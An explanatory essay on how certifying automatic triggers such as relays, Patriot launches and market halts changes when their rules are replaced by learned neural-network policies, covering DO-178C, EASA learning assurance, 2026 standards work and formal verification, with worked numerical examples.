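# What certification loses when rule-based automatic triggers become learned policies

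## How automatic triggers work and what it means to certify one

An automatic trigger is a device that takes a consequential action by itself when its inputs meet a condition. Examples include air-defence batteries that launch interceptors, relays that cut off a faulty power line and exchange systems that stop all trading. Traditionally, an engineer or a committee wrote the conditions as thresholds and if-then rules, and anyone with the document could list the rules and test them one by one. Regulators and test laboratories built their approval methods around this rule-based logic. A neural network can now do the same job, but its conditions are set by training and nobody writes them down. How much of the old approval still applies depends on what it was based on, so this section starts with triggers whose rules people can read.

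### Three triggers

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors at those it classifies as threats. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode is useful to the Army because an incoming ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step. Its danger became plain in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

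A protective relay measures the current on part of a power grid and, when it detects a fault such as a short circuit, sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker, which interrupts the current. Relays seldom have to act, but *Protection relays*, a page from the testing company KEMA Labs, warns of severe consequences if a relay fails or operates unintentionally.

A stock-market circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, halts trading when prices fall far enough. The US version compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its previous day's close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, lists thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. If the index closed yesterday at 7,000, the halts come at 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading across the market for 15 minutes, and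 a fall of 20 percent at any time stops it for the rest of the day. The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day, according to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. MIAX Pearl (2026), a US stock exchange, listed all three thresholds as current in a September 2026 rule filing.

### False triggers and missed triggers

A false trigger occurs when the system acts and should not have, and a missed trigger occurs when it fails to act and should have. For Patriot, a false trigger fires a missile at a friendly aircraft, and a missed trigger lets a warhead through. For a relay, a false trigger cuts power to customers on a healthy line, and a missed trigger leaves a faulted line energized.

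Adjusting a threshold to reduce one error tends to increase the other, because the measurements of safe and dangerous cases overlap. Suppose that a large motor draws 900 amperes for a few seconds as it starts, while a short circuit at the far end of the same line draws only 700. A relay that trips at 600 amperes catches the fault but also cuts off the motor, while one that trips at 1,000 lets the motor start but misses the fault. If x is the measured current and c is the threshold, the false-trigger rate is P(x ≥ c | no fault) and the missed-trigger rate is P(x < c | fault). Raising c can never increase the false-trigger rate or reduce the missed-trigger rate.

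Extra information is the way around this, but getting it usually has a drawback, often delay. In July 2026 the Korea Exchange halted trading in Seoul after its main index had stayed more than 8 percent down for over a minute, as Xinhua reported in *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Under such a rule, one bad price that vanishes within seconds cannot stop the market, but a real crash runs for a minute longer. Patriot's semi-automatic mode similarly accepts delay in exchange for information, since the operator may know something about the aircraft that the radar does not show, but asking the operator takes seconds.

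Someone must choose which errors an automatic trigger will risk, and when the trigger is a written rule, that choice is usually on record. In May 2026 the US exchanges proposed price limits for overnight trading in the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026). The lower limit would be 20 percent below the lower of two recent prices, and the upper limit 20 percent above the higher. The exchanges conceded that these limits might block some legitimate price movements, but judged that the protection against erroneous trades was worth it. They also proposed a minimum width of $3 for shares that closed at $1 or more, because 20 percent of a very cheap share is only cents, and limits that narrow would block too many legitimate movements.

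The market-wide thresholds have a similar history. Until February 2013, as the SEC explained to investors at the time, they were declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent in a different index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average. SEC staff had asked the exchanges to revisit them because the market rarely reached them. Changing the balance between the two errors meant publicly changing three numbers and the index.

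### A relay worked out in full

The overcurrent relay shows how much a written condition can settle in advance. An engineer chooses two settings. The pickup is the current above which the relay starts timing. The time multiplier setting, or TMS, stretches or shrinks the delay before it trips. A standard curve then fixes everything else. Póka (2016), in *Three-phase time overcurrent protection function*, a technical description of one such relay function, gives the constants for the curve that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) calls inverse:

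t = TMS × 0.14 / (M^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the delay in seconds and M is the measured current divided by the pickup. The curve is "inverse" because a larger current, which does damage faster, gets a shorter delay.

If a relay has a pickup of 400 amperes and a TMS of 0.1, a fault that draws 800 amperes gives an M of 2. Two to the power 0.02 is 1.01396, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.01396. Dividing 0.14 by that gives 10.03, and multiplying by the TMS gives a delay of 1.00 second. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables* lists the delays for a TMS of 1, so an engineer only has to scale them.

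| Fault current | M | Delay at TMS = 1 | Delay at TMS = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 A | 2 | 10.03 s | 1.00 s |
| 2,000 A | 5 | 4.28 s | 0.43 s |
| 4,000 A | 10 | 2.97 s | 0.30 s |

So the engineer knows, before anyone installs the relay, what it will do at any constant current. At 390 amperes it will do nothing, however long the current lasts. Engineers can therefore plan several relays together. If a second relay nearer the power station has the same pickup and a TMS of 0.3, it takes 1.28 seconds to trip at M = 5, while the relay closer to the fault takes 0.43 seconds. The relay closer to the fault trips first, so fewer customers lose power.

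The formula's limits are also documented. Póka calls its result the "theoretical" operating time and allows an error of 5 percent or 15 milliseconds, whichever is greater, so the trip at M = 10 should come between 0.28 and 0.31 seconds. Above 20 times the pickup, that relay's delay no longer shrinks as the current rises. The formula also assumes a constant current, but real fault currents vary while the relay is timing. For varying currents, the engineers' professional society, IEEE (1996), standardised an integral equation in which the relay adds up dt/t(M) from moment to moment and trips when the sum reaches 1. This takes more work to calculate, but an engineer can still do it on paper. For example, half a second at M = 2 uses up about half of the total. If the current then jumps to M = 10, the other half takes 0.15 seconds, and the relay trips 0.65 seconds after the fault began.

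### Certification and assurance

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on stated evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The IEC's *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2009) specifies the logic of the relay's overcurrent function, how to declare its accuracy, how and at which points to test it, and what the type test report must contain. A type test examines a sample of a design, and its result applies to every unit built to that design. Independent laboratories such as KEMA Labs run the tests and issue certificates. The tests cover only a few currents, but engineers reasonably trust the relay at the others because they know that the curve between the test points is smooth and always falls as the current rises. A relay that computes the curve correctly at M = 5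 and M = 10 could not plausibly go wrong at M = 7, except through a programming error in a branch that no test reached. Software standards for critical systems therefore also call for measuring how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised.

Assurance for market halts comes from public rule text, a regulator's review and rehearsal, as there is no type test. Certain members of the New York exchanges must join at least one industry-wide test of the halt mechanism each year, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) scheduled one for a Saturday morning in April. Afterwards, the firms had to attest that they could, or had tried to, receive the halt and resume messages and send orders after a halt.

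Reading a rule can expose an error that no rehearsal has. The US rule stopped trading after a 20 percent fall "for the remainder of the trading day". That was harmless while no exchange opened before 4:00 a.m., but then several exchanges planned overnight sessions starting at 9:00 p.m. ABC News reported a launch date of 6 December 2026 in *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). As MIAX Pearl explained, the old wording would have required exchanges with an overnight session to reopen on the evening of the crash, cutting short the intended pause. Comparing the rule with the new timetable was enough to reveal this without a crash. The exchanges agreed to write 4:00 a.m. on the following trading day into the rule, and MIAX Pearl timed its change for the launch date.

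The "stated use" in the definition matters as much as the evidence, because evidence gathered for one use does not automatically carry over to another. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There, almost any risk of error was tolerable. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where misidentification is more likely and may kill friendly crews. Although the rules were readable, Hawley's early studies found them too "brittle" for that setting, by which he meant unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

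### Conditions that nobody wrote

A learned policy maps inputs to actions using parameters set by training, so no person wrote its conditions. Power engineers already have some experience with the underlying technique. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023) lists a neural network that detects a certain kind of electric arc among existing applications. Trials of learned relays have followed.

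Many such policies are ReLU networks (for "rectified linear unit"). Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. A miniature one, with invented weights, can stand in for the relay. Its inputs are M, as before, and d, the number of seconds the current has stayed at that level. It has two units and a final score:

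h₁ = max(0, M + 2d − 4)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5M + d + 1)

s = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ − 0.5

The relay trips when s is above zero. At M = 5 and d = 0.5 seconds, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and s is 1.1, so the relay trips. At M = 2 and the same d, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.5 and s is −0.8, so it does not trip.

Training sets the weights. The designers start with arbitrary values and run the network on recorded or simulated cases for which they know the right answer. A program measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. In another common method, the policy acts in a simulator and is scored on the results instead of being compared with right answers. The designers choose the examples, the size of the network and the measure of error, which can count a missed trigger as, say, ten times worse than a false one, but they do not choose the conditions under which the relay will trip.

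Suppose that a training case has M = 2 and d = 2, and that it was a real fault. The network's score is −0.1, so it fails to trip. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the training step adjusts only the three numbers in the last line, each by 0.05 times whatever it multiplied. They become 0.9, −0.5 and −0.45, the score rises to 0.35, and the network now trips. The step also changes how the network responds to currents that the example did not contain. At M = 4, the delay drops from 0.31 to 0.25 seconds. At M = 0.5, which is healthy load at half the pickup, the network should never trip, but it now does so after 3.06 seconds instead of 3.75. The IEC relay cannot make this mistake, because its timing starts only above the pickup. The network has no such condition unless the examples happen to produce one. A few cases of long-lasting healthy load would push the weights in the right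 direction, but only if somebody thought to include them.

In a network this small, a patient reader can find the flaw with algebra. Each of the two units is either at zero or above it, which makes four combinations, and within each combination the score is a straight-line formula. For example, with both units above zero, the score was 1.1M + d − 4.3 before the training step. A network with 100 units has up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. Inputs can reach only some of these, but still far too many for anyone to read as a list of rules.

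Designers usually freeze the weights after training, so the network is then a fixed function, like the IEC formula. The same inputs give the same output, and anyone with the file can inspect every weight. Some policies keep learning in service or choose among actions at random, but even a fixed network is hard to certify because no one can check it against a list of intended conditions. Correct trips at M = 5 and M = 10 also give an engineer less reason to trust the network at M = 7 than they would with the formula, because nobody chose the curve between those points.

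## What the standards ask for and what a network cannot supply

Two standards contain most of what engineers expect of the software in an automatic trigger. DO-178C, published in 2011, covers airborne software, and IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in industry, such as the controller that shuts down a chemical reactor if its pressure gets too high. Both grade their requirements by the harm a failure could do. DO-178C has levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, with SIL 4 the strictest. Both standards set out what developers must write down, check and keep, but not the threshold of any relay. DO-178C lists these duties as objectives, 71 of them at Level A and 26 at Level D.

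The committees that wrote both standards assumed that people would write the logic. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) observe in *ML meets aerospace*, a review of how aviation might certify AI, that the whole process "assumes human-designed systems with good intentions". Some of the requirements are still useful without that assumption, but others lose most of their purpose.

### Tracing each requirement to the code

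A relay might have a slightly richer rule than the overcurrent curve, such as "trip if A and (B or C)", where A means that the current is above the pickup, B that the voltage at the relay has collapsed, and C that the relay at the other end of the line reports a fault. DO-178C requires traceability, so the developers link this requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow the links forward to see whether the developers missed a requirement, and backward to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a line that trips the relay on some fourth condition.

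In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) checked a neural network with frozen weights against each objective in DO-178C. They judged it practically impossible to map the weights to particular functions, and concluded that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives. Even the miniature relay network has this problem, because none of its nine numbers alone implements the requirement "never trip below the pickup". All nine together determine what the network does both at half the pickup and at five times the pickup.

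Developers can still trace requirements at a coarser level. They can link the whole network to the whole list of requirements, and each requirement to the training examples that illustrate it, which would reveal any requirement that had no examples. But nobody can follow these links through training to see what the network learned from the examples.

### Measuring how much of the logic the tests have tried

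Structural coverage shows when tests have left part of a program untried. DO-178C specifies a finer measure at each higher level, and IEC 61508 recommends similar measures, up to the finest at SIL 4. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of tests needed to satisfy each measure for the rule "trip if A and (B or C)".

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required | Fewest tests |
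|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage | 4 |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision has gone both ways | 2 |
| C | Major | Every statement has run | 1 |
| D | Minor | None | – |

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this for the example.

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
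|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Trip |
| 2 | False | True | False | No trip |
| 3 | True | False | False | No trip |
| 4 | True | False | True | Trip |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. The same is true of B in tests 1 and 3, and of C in tests 3 and 4. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but more than a million for a decision with 20 conditions. MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests for that decision.

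Full coverage does not prove that the code is right. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the expected outcome and achieve full MC/DC, but the relay would trip on a healthy current whenever the other end reported a fault. Replacing test 2 with one where A is false, B is false and C is true would catch the mistake, and so would a colleague who compared the line with the requirement. Coverage is one check among several, and most of the others depend on somebody being able to read the rule.

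The measure is nearly useless for a network. A network's code consists of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, and almost any input runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100 percent of a network's code. The miniature relay network's code can go either way in three places, because each of its two units can be at zero or above it, and the final score can be above zero or not. Together, the two inputs from the worked example, M = 5 and M = 2 after half a second, produce both outcomes in all three places. These two tests therefore satisfy even the Level A measure, but the network gives a sensible answer to both, so they do not reveal its false trip on long-lasting healthy load.

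Researchers have proposed measures for networks, such as counting the units, or combinations of units, that the tests have switched on. Four inputs reach all four combinations in the miniature network: the two already mentioned, M = 3 after a quarter of a second, and M = 5 after two seconds. The network handles all four correctly but still has the flaw, because the input that causes its false trip switches on the same combination of units as M = 5 after two seconds, where a trip is correct. Dmitriev and colleagues say that methods of this kind are often still in their infancy.

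Coverage is useful in DO-178C because developers measure it after writing tests from the requirements. Any code those tests missed means that a requirement, a test or the code itself is wrong. Developers can still write tests from the requirements for a network, but measuring coverage will always show that the tests missed no code.

### Testing at the edges of a rule

Programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, for example by writing "greater than" where they meant "at least". DO-178C therefore calls for tests at the edges of the permitted ranges and beyond them, and IEC 61508 highly recommends boundary tests from SIL 2 upwards. For a pickup of 400 amperes, a tester might try 399 and 401. If the relay behaves correctly at both, the tester can reasonably assume that it handles every current below 399 correctly too, because the code makes the same comparison for all of them.

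Tests of this kind remain useful for a network wherever there is a written requirement. Under the IEC formula, with the settings used earlier, a relay trips within half a second when the current is at least about 3.98 times the pickup. The miniature network's threshold at half a second is 3.63, so a test at 3.9 exposes the discrepancy. Dmitriev and colleagues likewise conclude that ordinary tests against written requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, apply to a network without modification.

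A passed test gives little reason to trust the network at neighbouring inputs, and the network has undocumented boundaries between tripping and not tripping. A tester who applies healthy load at half the pickup for three seconds finds nothing wrong, but one who applies it for four seconds sees a false trip. A tester would choose four seconds only by luck or because they suspected a problem, and a learned relay with dozens of voltage and current samples as inputs has such boundaries in dozens of dimensions.

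### Second readers, later changes and accident investigations

At Levels A and B, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to perform some checks, including whether the requirements are accurate and consistent and whether the algorithms are accurate. IEC 61508 requires a more independent final assessor at higher safety integrity levels, from another person at SIL 1 to another organisation at SIL 4. For rule-based logic, a second reader can object to the rule itself, which is probably how the misplaced brackets would be found. Someone who reviews a learned relay can examine the requirements, the choice of examples, the training program and the test results, but cannot read the trip condition and disagree with it. Such a review is still useful, since a reviewer who asked to see the cases of long-lasting healthy load might have prevented the false trip.

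IEC 61508 also requires developers to analyse the impact of a change to safety software before they make it, so that they know which parts to verify again. If an engineer raises a relay's pickup from 400 to 450 amperes, the formula gives every delay that will change, and the engineer can check each neighbouring relay against the new figures. Long rule sets can be harder to change, as the makers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems discovered, but a person can still work out where a change in a written rule will have effects. The miniature network's single training step, by contrast, also shifted the delays at other currents. After retraining a network, developers have to assume that any of its outputs may have changed.

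Developers can respond by rerunning all their tests, and since a computer does this, it may take less effort than carefully analyzing a rule change. But the tests can only reveal changes in the cases they sample. The two tests that gave the miniature network full coverage produce the same decisions before and after the training step, so they would not have detected the change.

After an accident, investigators ask why the device acted. With a written rule and a record of the inputs, they can identify the condition that was met and ask whether it was sensible. With a frozen network, if the device kept its inputs and the exact version of its weights, they can replay the decision and vary one input at a time to see what would have reversed it. They might learn that the relay would not have tripped if the load had lasted half a second less. But they would not find a condition that someone had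 chosen, so they could not say which other cases the same mistake affects.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the training magazine Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft safety functions. In the same article, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a milder position. It proposes to make organisations keep traceable records for investigators and monitor the system in service. The records would make a replay possible, which addresses the pilots' objection about tracking but not their objection about understanding.

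### Where the existing standards stop

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless found a way to meet DO-178C at Level D. The standard distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. In their scheme, engineers train the network before software development begins and hand it over as a finished design. The written requirements that guided the training count as high-level requirements. The network, including its weights, counts as the low-level requirements because a programmer can translate its arithmetic into code without further instructions.

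Almost all the objectives that a network has trouble meeting concern low-level requirements or code coverage, and those do not apply at Level D. The developers must still write and check the high-level requirements, test the program against them in normal and abnormal conditions, show that it runs on the intended computer, and control every version of the software and data. They can do all of this with a network. The scheme covers only networks that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service.

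DO-178C lets developers keep configuration tables in separate data files, but they must verify all behaviour that results from a file's contents. This is practical for a short table of settings. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a network's weights as such a file, so that developers would certify only the simple program that reads it. They rejected the idea because they deem the required verification impossible for a large network.

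The argument does not extend to Level C, where the low-level requirements must themselves be accurate, consistent, traceable and covered by tests. In this scheme, those requirements are a file of weights that no reviewer can read. DO-331, the standard's supplement on model-based design, lets developers run a model on test cases in place of some reviews. Dmitriev and colleagues think running a network on test data could similarly satisfy most of the verification objectives, but not those on traceability and coverage. In a later paper on Level C, the same group could no longer set those objectives aside.

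Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. A trigger that can cause a crash, or fail to prevent one, needs a higher level, so the result covers few of the devices for which certification matters most. It does show that the obstacle lies specifically in low-level requirements and their verification, and the UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) identifies the same obstacle. The Authority warns in its regulatory notice that these differences may create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning other parts of the system that limit the harm.

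Luettig and colleagues examined system safety and hardware as well as software, and reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components at the time. They give three reasons why the standards do not apply directly: data specify the behaviour, the model's outputs are uncertain, and inspecting the inside of a network verifies little. Their test case is a system that identifies which lamp someone has plugged into an aircraft's electronics, by measuring how voltage varies with current, and then controls it. If the network mistakes one colour of lamp for another, safety is unaffected. If it mistakes some other device for a lamp and the system drives it as one, it could start a fire, which the safety assessment classes as catastrophic. The network makes the same kind of mistake in both cases, so the assurance level it needs depends on how the rest of the system acts on its output.

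IEC 61508 has received less attention of this kind. Its 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence in one row of a table, as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. A learned trigger is a different application, but the entry offers little support for using one.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute because engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking requirements down into ever smaller ones, as EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The data and the training determine that behaviour, so the evidence has to come from them and from checks on the trained system.

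The agency developed the procedure with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W, with an extra descent and ascent in the middle for data and training. A learned relay would go through it roughly as follows.

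The engineers begin with the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the relay may work. They might specify currents from zero to 20 times the pickup, certain lengths of line and the largest motor that customers may start. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can check whether a given trip happened under conditions the developers had prepared the relay for, even though they cannot trace it to a rule.

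Next, the developers turn the domain into requirements for data. The examples must be correct and must cover the domain's conditions, such as distant faults, motor starts and healthy load that lasts for minutes, in suitable proportions. The developers divide the examples into one set for training, one for comparing candidate networks and one for the final test. This step gives reviewers a real chance to find omissions, but a list of conditions can look complete and still lack the combination that matters. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on how to derive the domain of a network from the operating domain of the system that contains it.

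Before training, the developers record how they will measure errors, which sizes and types of network they will try, and how they will choose among them. They then train the candidates and pick the best. Recording the criteria in advance makes it harder to adjust them to fit whatever the network achieves.

Developers then run the chosen network on the test set, which it has not processed before. They must be able to use the result to estimate how the network will perform on new cases, and they report its failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Developers who test one network after another on the same data will eventually find one that passes by luck, so Cima and colleagues warn that repeated use of the test set needs careful control.

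Finally, the developers transfer the network to the relay's processor and verify it again there. They check its speed and memory use. They also check its answers, which the transfer can change because engineers often store the weights with fewer digits to fit a network onto a small chip. If they rounded the last three weights of the retrained miniature network to the nearest half, its delay at twice the pickup would fall from 1.73 to 1.67 seconds. That change would rarely matter, but in a larger network many small roundings can add up. Meanwhile, an independent check confirms that the team used the data as planned, and ordinary system tests against the requirements complete the W.

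Two of these steps still lack settled methods. EASA commissioned a research project on how to show that data are complete, that a network will perform well on new cases and that small disturbances will not disrupt it. EASA reports that the team tried methods on three aviation applications, including collision avoidance for drones, and delivered its final report in May 2024. The concept paper also requires developers to quantify how well performance will carry over to new data. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's own guidance acknowledges that the mathematical bounds that could supply this number are typically too loose for large networks.

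### The rules in December 2026

None of this was yet a finished set of rules. EASA published the latest version of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from scores in a simulator, and to "advanced automation", in which the person in charge may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). That category would include most automatic triggers. Comments were due by 12 August, and in early December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed the document as a proposal. Concept papers are not binding, although EASA has applied earlier ones to individual projects through special conditions, according to its AI roadmap.

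EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it plans a second proposal to connect them to the existing aviation rules. It told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that act by themselves under human supervision before 2035, and expects systems that people cannot override only in 2050.

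The industry's standard was also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. It began by studying why the existing standards fall short, which SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* presents as the groundwork for a new one. The new standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported in August 2025 that a first ballot on the draft had drawn about 1,800 comments and that the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

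Developers will be able to use its first edition only up to Level C, and only for networks that learn from examples with known answers and do not change in service. Level C is one level higher than Dmitriev and colleagues reached with the old standards, but still below the levels for hazardous and catastrophic failures. The restriction to learning from examples excludes policies that learn by acting in a simulator. EUROCAE plans an analysis for June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

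The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and proposes to begin with simpler, less critical uses. Luettig and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as bottom-up because the agency gains experience by working with applicants before it writes guidance. The roadmap is a plan, so an applicant cannot certify a trigger by complying with it. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) surveyed American and European documents on AI in aviation, space and nuclear power in November 2026. They concluded that the documents "are not one certification regime" but found agreement on several principles, including an independent check on every consequential action.

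Other industries were no further along. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing a standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, which ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, listed as a draft in June. For road vehicles, ISO published a specification on AI safety in 2024, ISO/PAS 8800. According to a passage from it quoted by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, nobody can give detailed requirements for a process or product that would make the remaining risk of AI acceptably low. Under the specification, developers instead build a safety argument for each project. This is sensible, but it leaves the assessor with much more to judge than a list of objectives would.

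The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from January 2027, is law. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", such as a device that uses them to stop a press when a hand comes near. The manufacturer may not certify such a component without involving an independent body. These systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the records are kept for a year. But the law does not specify what evidence should convince the independent body. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights the manufacturer froze before selling it. If it does not, the extra scrutiny would not apply to the kind of learned trigger that companies are most likely to sell.

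### Whether evidence about the process is enough

The case for learning assurance starts from the fact that the old standards also rely largely on process. DO-178C does not require anyone to estimate how often a program will fail. Authorities accept Level A software when its developers have met 71 objectives, because decades of flying have given them confidence in the method. On this view, it would be inconsistent to reject a network because its evidence is about process.

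SAE International and EUROCAE add that engineers still assess the hazards of the whole system and may not use the new standard if the network could contribute to a sufficiently serious failure. The network cannot change after approval. It must also reach stated levels of performance, which the developers measure on the finished network, running on its intended hardware. The committee sees safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable errors. This argument is strong for a function whose occasional mistakes another part of the system can compensate for.

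The two processes differ in whether a reviewer can read what the device will do in the material they produce. When programmers follow DO-178C, each stage produces a document or a piece of code that describes what the device will do, and a reviewer can compare it with the stage before. The process record is informative about the device's function because it contains that function in readable form. The W-shaped process also produces many documents, but the file of weights alone determines when the device trips, and a reviewer can learn what that file does only by running it.

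Two teams that train a relay with the same data, settings and procedure, but from different random starting weights, will get different networks. Both networks may pass the final test even if one trips on long-lasting healthy load, because the test set lacks such cases. The process evidence is identical for both, so an assessor cannot use it to tell which network is faulty. Two programmers working from the same requirement may also write different programs, and one may misplace the brackets, but a reader can see that difference in the code.

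Luettig and colleagues assessed their lamp-recognition system by EASA's method and by the Overarching Properties, an alternative that researchers developed with NASA and the FAA. They showed that they had followed EASA's development process and met key objectives, though many others did not apply because EASA had written them with a human user in mind. The Overarching Properties require an argument that the stated behaviour is what people actually want, that the system carries it out correctly under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. Luettig and colleagues found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt this argument. This is only one system, but it shows that a team can satisfy much of a process and still have substantial doubts about the product.

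The last of the three claims is especially hard to support for a network. In ordinary software, code that no requirement calls for is a separate piece that developers can examine or delete. The miniature network has no separate piece responsible for its false trip, because the same nine numbers produce both the false trip and the correct ones.

The reply does not rule out learning assurance at the lower levels, where the system can tolerate errors and tests can show roughly how frequent they are. The committee's limit at Level C is consistent with that judgement. But as the harm a single wrong action can do increases, a record of careful training counts for less, and certification has to rely more on direct evidence of what the finished network does.

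## What can be proved about a learned policy

The most direct evidence about a finished network would come from formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. A test of a relay covers one current for one duration, but a proof can cover every current below the pickup for every duration up to a minute.

Verifying a network f means proving that its output f(x) satisfies a property P for every input x in a set X. A program that attempts this, called a verifier, usually searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates P. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

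The miniature relay network trips when its score s = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ − 0.5 is above zero, where h₁ = max(0, M + 2d − 4) and h₂ is never negative. Suppose X contains every healthy current, with M from 0 to 1, for durations d of up to 1.5 seconds, and P is the property that s is not above zero. Then M + 2d − 4 is never above zero, so h₁ is 0. Since h₂ can only lower the score, s is at most −0.5 and the relay never trips. This proves P for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. If X includes durations of up to four seconds, P fails, and a verifier could return the counterexample M = 0.5 and d = 4, where s is 0.25. This is the false trip on healthy load that the coverage measures missed.

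### Bounds and splits

Larger networks need a systematic method, and two units are enough to show how it works. Let

f = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

where ReLU(z) means max(0, z), and x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the property to prove is that f never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because f is simply the distance between x and y.

Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the network. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, even though the two can never both be above zero.

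We can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, the first unit outputs x − y, which is at most 1, and the second outputs 0. If x is less than y, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs y − x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all of X, so f is at most 1 throughout X and the property holds.

Branch-and-bound automates this procedure. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by the sign of one unit's input or by halving the range of a network input. It repeats this on each part until every part satisfies the property or one part yields a counterexample.

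Better bounds mean fewer splits. In bound propagation, a verifier can carry straight-line formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

f ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1

Here x and y cancel, and the verifier reaches the exact answer without splitting. In a deep network the straight lines fit less well and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so verifiers generally need to split as well.

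### Why the worst case is hard

Verifying a ReLU network with n units can require checking up to 2^n cases, because each unit can be active or inactive. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

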